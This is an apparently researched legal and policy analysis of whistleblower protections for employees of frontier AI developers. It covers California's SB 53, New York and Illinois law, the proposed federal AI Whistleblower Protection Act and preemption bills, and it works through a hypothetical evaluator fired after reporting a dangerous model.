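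The company's heavier burden applies only to its reasons for the dismissal. The employee must still prove that the law protected her report, which under section 1107.1 means showing that she was a covered employee with reasonable cause for her belief. She also needs evidence that someone involved in the dismissal knew or suspected that she had reported. Reporting anonymously therefore makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove.

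An employee who wins the first step can still lose the case at the second. In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), a jury found that an employee's reports had contributed to the dismissal but that the department would have dismissed the employee anyway. A California appeals court held that the second finding was a complete defence under section 1102.6.

Timing can help with the first step. Since 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code has presumed retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected conduct, though the employer can rebut this. The section refers to the chapter that contains section 1102.5. SB 53's protections are in a separate chapter, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not benefit from the presumption.

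### An evaluator fired 29 days after her report

Suppose a covered employee at a large frontier developer earns $300,000 a year and has $1.2 million in unvested equity, which she will receive in eight quarterly instalments if she stays. The events of 2026 are as follows:

- **10 February.** She gets an excellent annual review.
- **20 April.** Her manager emails her about two late evaluation reports.
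- **1 June.** She tells the attorney general that an unreleased model gives novices usable help with a pathogen. She knows of no law the company is breaking.
- **12 June.** The director of her department writes to a colleague that she is probably "talking to Sacramento".
- **30 June.** The director fires her, citing the late reports.
- **15 August.** She would have received her next $150,000 of equity.

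She has a strong case on the first step because the director suspected her of reporting and fired her 18 days after writing that message. The company's best evidence on the second step is the April email, because her manager wrote it before she contacted anyone. But the company has to prove that it would have fired her over the late reports, not just that they were late. If two colleagues submitted their reports even later and only received warnings, the company will probably lose.

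But if her name had been on a list of redundancies that the chief executive approved on 20 May, the company would probably win, even if the director was glad to see her go.

Dismissal for a security breach is harder to assess. Suppose the company fires her because she copied the evaluation file to a personal drive on 29 May. It can argue that it dismisses anyone who does this, and will have a good defence if it has dismissed others for similar copying unrelated to whistleblowing. She would reply that she copied the file only to make her report, so the reason for firing her isn't "independent" of the report. Courts haven't yet decided how section 1107.1 applies here. AI employees are likely to face this situation often, since OpenAI also cited its policies on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

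### Court orders while the case continues

The evaluator's lawsuit could take years, and she would miss her next equity instalment within seven weeks. Section 1107.1(h) lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order in the meantime. She can file in any county where the violation allegedly happened, or where the person accused of it lives or does business.

A California judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction normally considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more without an order. Employees often struggle with the second factor because a court can usually compensate them for lost pay later. Under SB 53, the employee need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees as well as the harm to her. The evaluator could show this effect with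 statements from teammates who have stopped raising concerns since her dismissal.

Under the section, judges must also decide whether temporary relief is "just and proper", so the company can argue that they keep some discretion. A judge may hesitate to put someone back in charge of sensitive tests alongside the director who fired her. A less disruptive order could put her on paid leave without access to the company's systems and let her equity continue to vest.

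The company can't suspend the order just by appealing. Under California's ordinary rules, an appeal automatically pauses an injunction that requires someone to do something, such as rehire an employee. Section 1107.1(i), which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, removes that pause. But the order can't stop the company from disciplining or dismissing the employee for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim.

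### Damages, fees and the $10,000 penalty

Section 1107.1 mentions lawsuits, injunctions and legal fees but not damages. LawAI expects employees who sue to be entitled to damages, and SB 53's remedies are in addition to those under other state laws. A careful lawyer would also claim wrongful termination in violation of public policy, for which California courts can award lost earnings and compensation for emotional distress. The courts can add punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

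The evaluator's main loss is her equity. Suppose that after four months she finds a job that pays $250,000 a year but includes no equity. Over the two years in which her old grant would have vested, she loses about $183,000 in salary and $1.2 million in equity, which is 87% of the total. The company would argue that she might have left before all the equity vested, or that nobody can reliably value shares in a private company. The company could also reduce the award by showing that she turned down a comparable job.

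The civil penalty adds very little. Section 1102.5 sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers too small to deter a large frontier developer. That maximum is 0.002% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer counts as large. The same company could pay up to $1 million for failing to publish a document that SB 53 requires. Since 2024 the penalty has gone to the employee, but it is for violations of section 1102.5, so it may not apply if she reported only a danger that broke no law.

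An employee who wins can also ask the court to order the company to pay her reasonable legal fees. This helps her find a lawyer, since the fees in a case about technical evidence could otherwise use up much of her award.

New York protects more reports of danger than California does, but it makes retaliation harder to prove.

| | California | New York, section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee must prove about motive | Her report contributed to the dismissal | Courts have generally required her to show that the company's stated reason is a pretext |
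| What the company must prove | It would have fired her anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | Nothing; it only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason |
| Interim orders | A lower standard than usual, with attention to the chilling effect | The court may grant an injunction |
| Compensation | Lost earnings and, through a public policy claim, emotional distress | Lost pay and benefits, with reinstatement or future pay in its place |
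| Punitive damages | For malice, oppression or fraud | For wilful, malicious or wanton violations |
| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000 under section 1102.5 | Up to $10,000 |
| Legal fees | The employee can recover hers if she wins | The same, but she may have to pay the employer's if her case had no basis in law or fact |
| Time limit | Generally three years for the statutory claims | Two years |

The late reports would hurt the evaluator's case more if she worked in New York and brought a claim there. She would have to persuade the court that they weren't the real reason she was fired, and the company wouldn't have to prove that it would have fired her over them anyway.

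### The OpenAI dismissal of January 2026

The dispute over OpenAI's firing of Ryan Beiermeister shows how hard it can be to judge an employer's motive from outside. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company fired Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence. She had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised child-safety concerns and that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections.

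Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the dismissal. A male colleague had accused Beiermeister of sex discrimination, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised. An advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the launch.

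Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove that the firing was retaliation. That fairly describes what outsiders can know, but an employee in California has less to prove. If the law protected her objections, she would only need to show that they contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. Its records could show when the colleague complained, who investigated, and how the company had treated other managers who faced similar accusations.

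A lawsuit might fail before it reached any of this. SB 53 wouldn't cover an objection to sexual content, which isn't a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would cover Beiermeister's concerns only if she reasonably believed the plan would break a law, such as one that protects children. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether she believed this, and she isn't known to have sued.

### The first lawsuits by AI safety employees

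No lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by November 2026. This is weak evidence of how often companies retaliate, because SB 53 had been in force for less than a year and an employee generally has three years to sue. Some claims may also be in private arbitration, since SB 53 doesn't prohibit contracts that require it.

A dismissal at xAI before SB 53 took effect gives the best idea of what such a case might look like. Devin Kim, an engineer, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that he repeatedly warned that the chatbot Grok could help users make bombs or biological weapons. Kim says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, replied that "AI safety is useless". Ba fired him on 15 September 2025, the week Kim planned to present his work on Grok's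 biases to the company's leaders.

These are Kim's allegations. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Kim's allegations about motive help his case. Ba had heard the warnings himself, so Kim wouldn't need to prove that the person who fired him knew about them. Kim also alleges that Ba made a series of accusations at the dismissal meeting and then withdrew them, and courts often treat changing explanations as evidence that an employer is hiding its real reason.

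The harder question is whether section 1102.5 protected the warnings. Kim objected in December 2024 that xAI gave AI safety too few resources, which could be the kind of policy disagreement that the California Supreme Court excluded from protection in *Kolla's*. His weapons warnings have a stronger claim to protection, because the complaint connects them to laws on weapons control and arms proliferation. It argues that Grok would be giving instructions to people xAI knew, or had reason to know, intended violence. The complaint also accuses Ba of misrepresenting a model to avoid testing required by European Union rules, but section 1102.5 doesn't cover violations of foreign law.

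SB 53 would have let Kim report a catastrophic biological weapons risk without identifying any law, but he would have had to show that he was a covered employee. He led xAI's research tools, and the company could argue that he cared about safety but was not responsible for it. His complaints to Ba would have met the act's rule on who receives a report, because Ba had authority over him, but his complaints to xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, might not have.

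A former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI has sued in federal court in California, claiming that the company fired him for warning about its robots, according to *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation*. Figure has said that it dismissed him for poor performance. The employer in the hypothetical evaluator's case uses the same defence, which is easier to make against employees who already have critical reviews.

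### How often employers retaliate

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what happened to earlier whistleblowers to help design a whistleblower programme for AI. They randomly sampled 30 people from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, recording details from interviews, news reports and academic work.

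Employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases. The lower figure assumes there was no retaliation in the unclear cases, and the higher figure assumes there was. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30% of the whistleblowers, and at least four of the 30 received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57% but helped those of 17 to 30%.

These figures probably overstate how often whistleblowers in general suffer retaliation. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the lists favour famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, and a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative, 17 confirmed cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

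Other studies show how much the retaliation rate depends on whom researchers count. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees named as whistleblowers in those cases, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 *National Business Ethics Survey*, 21% of private-sector employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. Most of these employees had reported internally, and much of what they reported was far less serious than a major fraud. An employee who tells the attorney general that her company's main product could kill thousands of people is closer to the whistleblowers in the fraud study.

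The harm can continue after a whistleblower wins. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies in cases that ended in settlements. Their rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Half reported stress-related health problems, and many felt the money hadn't been worth what they went through.

### Whether legal protection helps

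Beri and Baker recommend banning retaliation because it is common and because fear of it discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers in their sample. This is a reasonable argument, but their data can't show that such a ban works. They didn't compare employees who had legal protection with similar employees who lacked it, and they couldn't study most people who stayed silent.

A favourable burden of proof may not be enough to protect employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses the same two steps as section 1107.1(g), but *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) found that in the first three years of decisions, employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing. Officials dismissed many claims because the employee or the report fell outside the act, so the employer never had to prove anything about its motives. SB 53 could produce the same result,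 since companies can dispute who is a covered employee and whether a risk is catastrophic. One advantage of SB 53 is that employees can go straight to court, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley claims start with a federal labour agency.

David Lochridge, one of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's data, reported a danger much like one that breaks no law. He was the director of marine operations at OceanGate, which was building the Titan submersible, and in 2018 he warned the company that its hull might be unsafe. OceanGate fired him. He complained to federal workplace safety officials, and the company sued him, accusing him of misusing its trade secrets, among other things. He settled and dropped his complaint. The Titan imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board. US Coast Guard investigators later criticised the slow official response to his complaint and called it a missed opportunity to intervene.

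Lochridge had some protection against retaliation on paper, but the officials who received his warning acted too slowly to help him or the passengers. Beri and Baker found that at least 40% of whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. If the attorney general's office can't assess technical warnings quickly, potential whistleblowers may reasonably have the same doubt.

### How far this evidence applies to AI companies

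Some of Beri and Baker's findings probably apply well to AI developers' employees. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral motives, and half first reported the problem internally, although at least 83% eventually reported it externally. Many AI safety researchers choose their jobs because they worry about the technology, and Kim says he asked about xAI's approach to safety before he joined. These researchers may be even more likely than other employees to raise a concern internally first.

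In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, and it typically lasted about three years. Nearly all the whistleblowers knew its general nature and scope. By contrast, an AI evaluator may have two weeks before a release, only one alarming result, and little idea of what safeguards another team is building. A system that eventually compensates her could still fail to prompt her to report in time.

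The personal consequences also differ. AI engineers with rare skills can often find another job quickly. A week before Kim sued, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced that he would be its president. But an employee who wants to keep working on the most powerful models has only a few possible employers, and Beri and Baker note that people in the industry often know each other socially. Fear of losing status or damaging relationships discouraged at least 47% of the whistleblowers in their sample. A court can't make rival companies trust someone they consider a leaker, even if it orders the former employer to pay for lost equity.

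There is less evidence from AI employees. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn withheld their names. This suggests that some current employees feared the consequences, but people who sign an open letter aren't typical employees. It would be useful to survey staff at several developers anonymously about whether they had seen a serious danger, whether they reported it, and whether they knew which reports the law protects.

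### Cash rewards

SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers. The best-known American model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker want an AI programme to pay at least a similar share.

There is decent evidence that money encourages reporting. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often earn a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. In their own sample of 30 whistleblowers, only 27% had a financial motive, but just four used a procedure that could have paid them.

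Some object that rewards attract weak or dishonest reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm as long as officials don't penalise companies because of them. This holds for an agency with enough staff to check its tips. California's attorney general has no technical unit for AI, so staff could miss an urgent report among many weak ones. But rewards don't necessarily lower the quality of reports. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that stronger incentives to report fraud against the government led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them.

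Payment could also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, though Beri and Baker consider the experimental evidence mixed. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) tested different incentives in surveys of more than 2,000 employees and found that a small reward could be worse than none. For example, an offer of $5,000 might insult an AI safety evaluator who already feels obliged to report a danger.

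Rewards could also jeopardize an employee's federal trade secret immunity, because a company could argue that one who expected a large payment didn't report "solely" to expose a suspected violation. California would need to provide that an employee who seeks a reward keeps her state protection, but it couldn't change the federal immunity.

The strongest objection to rewards is that they may be too small to offset what an employee risks. A share of 10 to 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000 per violation. Even at 30%, the state would need to collect about $6.7 million for the reward to match the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could reach that level if a court counted many violations, as one did in *Johnson & Johnson*, but an employee deciding whether to report couldn't rely on that.

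If a danger is lawful, there may be no penalty to share with the whistleblower. The state could instead pay a fixed sum for valuable warnings, but officials would have to estimate how much a disaster that never happened would have cost. They would also have to decide whether to pay safety evaluators for reporting what their employers already pay them to find. Beri and Baker raise this second problem for auditors, and it applies to most employees covered by SB 53.

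Rewards therefore suit reports of violations, such as a developer's false statements about its tests, much better than reports of lawful dangers. For reports of lawful dangers, a state could more easily run a fund that replaced part of a dismissed employee's pay and covered her legal costs until a court ruled. Officials would only need to check that she had lost her job and had a plausible retaliation claim. The fund wouldn't replace $1.2 million in equity, but with its help the evaluator could afford to continue her lawsuit instead of accepting a low settlement.

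## Federal and state bills that would change the route

In California, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has clear protection only if the danger is catastrophic and her job includes responsibility for safety incidents. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect more people and more kinds of reports. Other federal proposals would override state frontier AI laws, perhaps including California's whistleblower protection. Congress had passed none of these measures by 1 December 2026.

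### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would bar employers from punishing current or former employees or independent contractors for certain reports about AI. It would protect workers outside safety roles and apply to employers that aren't frontier developers. The bill defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays a person to work, so it could cover a start-up with one small model.

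The bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Unlike SB 53, it would protect a security engineer who reports a risk of theft alone, and she wouldn't have to estimate how many people the thief might hurt.

The bill would also protect reports of an "AI violation", which can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could therefore report a danger even if it broke no law. The bill sets no minimum number of victims, so an evaluator could report a dangerous model without knowing whether it would hurt 30 people or 300.

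Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The first point is somewhat overstated, because the bill protects an employee who reports conduct she "reasonably believes" is a violation, even if she is wrong about the company's response.

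But the wording could hurt an employee who contacts the attorney general on the day she sees an alarming result, because her company hasn't yet failed to act on it. In practice, she might have to tell a manager and wait, much as New York's section 740 usually requires.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act". An employee who copies a test report without permission may break section 502 of California's Penal Code, and her employer could argue that she therefore loses the bill's protection. A court might treat her disclosure separately from the copying, but she couldn't count on that. The bill gives her no immunity from prosecution or from a trade secret claim.

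### Reports to a state attorney general

The bill lists "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General" among those who may receive a report. In a federal statute, "the Attorney General" normally means the head of the US Justice Department. But the list also includes "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", and a state attorney general's office is a law enforcement agency. A similar list in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act specifies a "Federal" agency, and the bill omits that word, which suggests that a state agency would qualify.

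An employee who told California's attorney general about a danger would therefore probably be protected. A company could still argue otherwise, because everyone else on the list of outside recipients is a federal official. Gitau and colleagues recommend naming state regulators and attorneys general in the bill, which would settle the question.

Reports that a company has broken a state AI law are harder to protect, because the federal bill's definition of an AI violation covers breaches of federal law but not state law. If a developer skipped a safety review that its published framework promised, it would breach SB 53, but an employee who reported only that breach would have no claim under the federal bill. She would have a stronger claim if she reported that the developer had released a dangerous model without the review, which could count as a failure to respond to a danger. She might also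 argue that the company had deceived its customers, in breach of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Neither argument would work if the company had only published a required document late.

A California employee who reports a breach of SB 53 could still rely on section 1102.5. That section doesn't cover independent contractors, so a contractor would have no protection under it or the bill unless she could also point to a danger or a federal violation. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to state AI laws. They point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act already protects federal employees who report a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation", without distinguishing between state and federal law.

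### Remedies and contracts

A worker would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Each side would have the same burden of proof as in California. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal fees.

The evaluator in the earlier example earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for four months. She lost $100,000 in pay, and the bill would award her double that amount. She is less certain to recover her $1.2 million in unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues think it could count as back pay or other damages under the bill's current wording, but they describe the case law as thin and contested. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

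Under the federal bill, an employee would have 90 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor, unless Congress adds a longer deadline, because the bill borrows the procedures of the federal aviation whistleblower law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but the bill applies that period to lawsuits in federal court, which can only follow a complaint to the Department. An employee who waited a year to complain could therefore lose her claim despite the six-year limit.

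Critics of the bill tend to miss another advantage of the borrowed procedures, which is that they can return an employee to her job before the case ends. Gitau and colleagues ask for court orders that would keep her in her job during the case. Under the aviation law, the department can already order an employer to reinstate a worker after a preliminary finding in her favour, and the employer's objection doesn't suspend the order. She would still have to wait for the investigation, whereas SB 53 lets a covered employee go straight to a judge.

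No contract could waive the bill's rights and remedies, and an employer couldn't force a worker into arbitration before she sought relief. SB 53 has no such rule on arbitration. The arbitration rule could be one of the bill's most useful provisions for AI developers' employees, because a public lawsuit would show other employees and the attorney general what the company is accused of hiding.

### Proposed amendments

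Gitau and colleagues published their amendments in July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a policy think tank. Several would close gaps that affect reports to a state attorney general.

The amendment that is hardest to draft concerns outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent evaluation organisation may test a developer's model under an unpaid partnership. The bill would stop her employer from punishing her for reporting the developer, since the violation need not be her employer's. But the developer doesn't pay her, so it isn't her employer under the bill, and she couldn't sue it for cutting off her access or pressing her organisation to dismiss her. The proposed amendment would protect anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. It would also extend the ban on retaliation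 to any entity that can influence her work under a contract.

Their civil penalty would be up to 1% of an organisation's worldwide annual revenue per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $5 million, which is 500 times the maximum under section 1102.5.

Other changes would help particular employees. The authors want:

- a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report
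- protection for people who help a colleague report, or who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law
- work authorisation for up to two years, renewable while the case continues, for employees whose visa status is at risk because of retaliation
- protection for public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious

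The visa proposal addresses a threat that money can't remove, because an engineer who depends on her employer's sponsorship may have to leave the country long before a court awards her back pay. The proposal would be hard to pass as part of a whistleblower bill because it would bring immigration policy into the debate. Public disclosure is difficult because an employee who wrongly tells the press that a model can help make a pathogen can't take the details back, whereas a report to an attorney general can stay confidential while officials check it.

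### The bill's progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version. In a statement published by Senator Coons's office (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that employees know first-hand about dangerous practices and shouldn't have to stay silent for fear of retaliation.

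The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, rather than to the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chaired. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

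Legal 500 reports that Grassley then tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 doesn't name an objector or say why the attempt failed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but attributing the failure of Grassley's bill to the same senators would be a guess.

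The trade associations that called SB 53's danger standard too subjective could object to the federal bill on the same ground, since it uses almost the same words. Opponents could also point out that the bill would apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, including many that have never lobbied on frontier models. Supporters can answer that federal employees have been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so judges already have decisions to guide them.

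The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This improves the bill's prospects but doesn't assure its passage. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so if 56 Democrats supported it, at least four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump, who dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House if all 435 members vote.

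Any bill that Congress hasn't passed expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The defence bill offered a last chance to pass such a bill's provisions before then. In November, lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to it, with most of the attention on exports of AI chips to China.

Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and may ask insiders for information. SB 53 doesn't clearly protect employees who give such information to Congress, and the promised investigations make that gap more pressing. Grassley's bill would protect employees who report to any member of Congress or help with a congressional investigation.

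### Federal bills that would override state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the bill would set national rules for large frontier developers and, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their authority over what happens when a model is deployed or afterwards.

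The draft contains its own whistleblower protections, but they didn't settle the argument over preemption. The labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised the preemption provisions, while two technology trade associations supported the draft as a whole. Lieu, who had sponsored the House whistleblower bill with Obernolte, joined other Democrats in saying that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

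Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the rules on catastrophic risk. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

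#### Whether California's whistleblower chapter would survive

The June draft would most clearly preempt SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and risk assessments, because they regulate how companies develop frontier models. It is less clear whether the draft would preempt section 1107.1. A developer would argue that the section isn't a law of general applicability, since it binds only frontier developers and is part of the same act. An employee would answer that it regulates how an employer treats its staff and doesn't affect how anyone builds a model.

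The employee has the better reading of the words "specifically regulating the development", but she might need an appeals court to confirm it. Even if she won, section 1107.1's protection for reporting breaches of SB 53 would shrink, because there would be few enforceable rules left to breach. She would still have the right to report a catastrophic danger, which doesn't depend on those rules.

Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive because it is a general employment law. It already covers violations of federal statutes, so an employee could tell California's attorney general that her company had broken the new federal rules. An accountant who learned that managers had concealed an incident would be in much the same position as before. New York's section 740, also a general employment law, should survive too and would still cover reports of danger.

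California's safety evaluators therefore have the most to lose. If a court held that federal law preempted section 1107.1, they would again need to suspect a violation to be protected, unless the federal law's own whistleblower protections covered reports to a state attorney general about danger.

After the elections, Trahan was working on a new version of the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would preempt only less stringent state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte. This would suit California better, but courts would have to decide what "less stringent" means for whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects fewer people than Grassley's bill would, but gives them faster access to a court. If Congress added protections like those in Grassley's bill to the FRONTIER Act, a developer could argue that California's protections are weaker, while an employee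 could argue that they are stronger. Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly preserving state laws against retaliation.

Grassley's bill has no clause that preempts state law. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law protecting nuclear industry whistleblowers didn't prevent one of them from also suing under state law. If the bill is enacted, an AI developer's employee could likewise probably use both it and California law.

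In December 2025, President Trump also tried to challenge state AI laws without new legislation by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, so employees keep their rights under it unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

#### The attorney general's remaining powers

Under the June draft, California's attorney general would probably lose the power to seek SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million. The office could still sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, false advertising law and public nuisance law, which apply to businesses generally. It might also be able to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce the federal rules, unless Congress ruled that out.

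California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so the draft wouldn't obviously end it. But the state wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, and OpenAI could argue that such an order would in effect regulate development. If a judge agreed, the attorney general could still punish false statements about a released model but would have much less power to act on a warning about an unreleased one.

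Federal preemption would limit what a state attorney general could do with employees' reports, though the office could still receive them. An employee who knew this might reasonably prefer to write to a federal agency, or to both.

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 without whistleblower protections of its own. An early draft would have protected employees who reported a risk of critical harm, but legislators removed that protection before passing the bill.

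Section 740 already covers reports of danger as well as violations, which reduces the loss. The RAISE Act will also give employees more violations to report. Where it requires a developer to follow its safety plan, an employee who sees the company ignore the plan will be able to cite a law the company has broken, which the plaintiff in *Cueto* could not do. She will normally still have to tell a supervisor first, even if she uses the attorney general's anonymous portal.

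The early draft could have added a rule for AI companies that had no such notice requirement and avoided arguments about whether an untested model poses a "substantial and specific" danger. New York's employees will have to wait for judges to settle that question.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, but employees there don't have to rely on it for protection. Illinois, like New York, protects more than reports of legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as an exception. Since 1 January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a government or law enforcement agency about a practice they believe in good faith breaks a state or federal law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They don't have to tell the company first.

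The good faith standard requires only an honest belief, so it is easier to meet than California's or New York's. The Illinois attorney general can also sue an employer for retaliation, so the office that receives a warning about a model may be able to defend the person who sent it. Breaches of SB 315 count as violations of state law under the Whistleblower Act. If Congress preempted SB 315, employees should still have the right to report a danger, because the Whistleblower Act applies to employers in every industry.

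Few of the leading developers' safety staff work in Illinois, so its law will probably help fewer people than California's. Employees in Texas have much less protection because the state has no general whistleblower statute for private companies, and its courts protect little more than a worker's refusal to commit a crime. Democrats won the Texas attorney general's office in November, according to Lau and colleagues. A new attorney general could invite AI employees to report but couldn't give them a right to sue their employers. Grassley's bill would make the most difference in states like Texas.

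### California's laws on evaluators and auditors

Governor Newsom signed two more California AI laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Lau and colleagues describe as frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. These evaluators and auditors are the outsiders most likely to find what a developer's own staff have missed, or to notice that its published account of a test is wrong.

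A certificate doesn't make an outside evaluator a covered employee, so the gaps in California's protection for outsiders remain. A developer could end the contract of a self-employed evaluator who reported it, and other developers might hesitate to hire her.

The attorney general's office has to decide quickly which technical warnings to take seriously, and certification would give it a reason to start with those from evaluators whose competence the state has already checked. But a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has power over that evaluator's income. Unless the law protects evaluators who report what they find, certification may make an audit look more independent than it is.

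### Who may report what, and to whom

The table compares the main laws with Grassley's bill. It assumes that Congress hasn't preempted any state law.

| Law or bill | Who may report | What they may report | To whom outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress and probably a state attorney general |
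| California, SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general or a federal authority |
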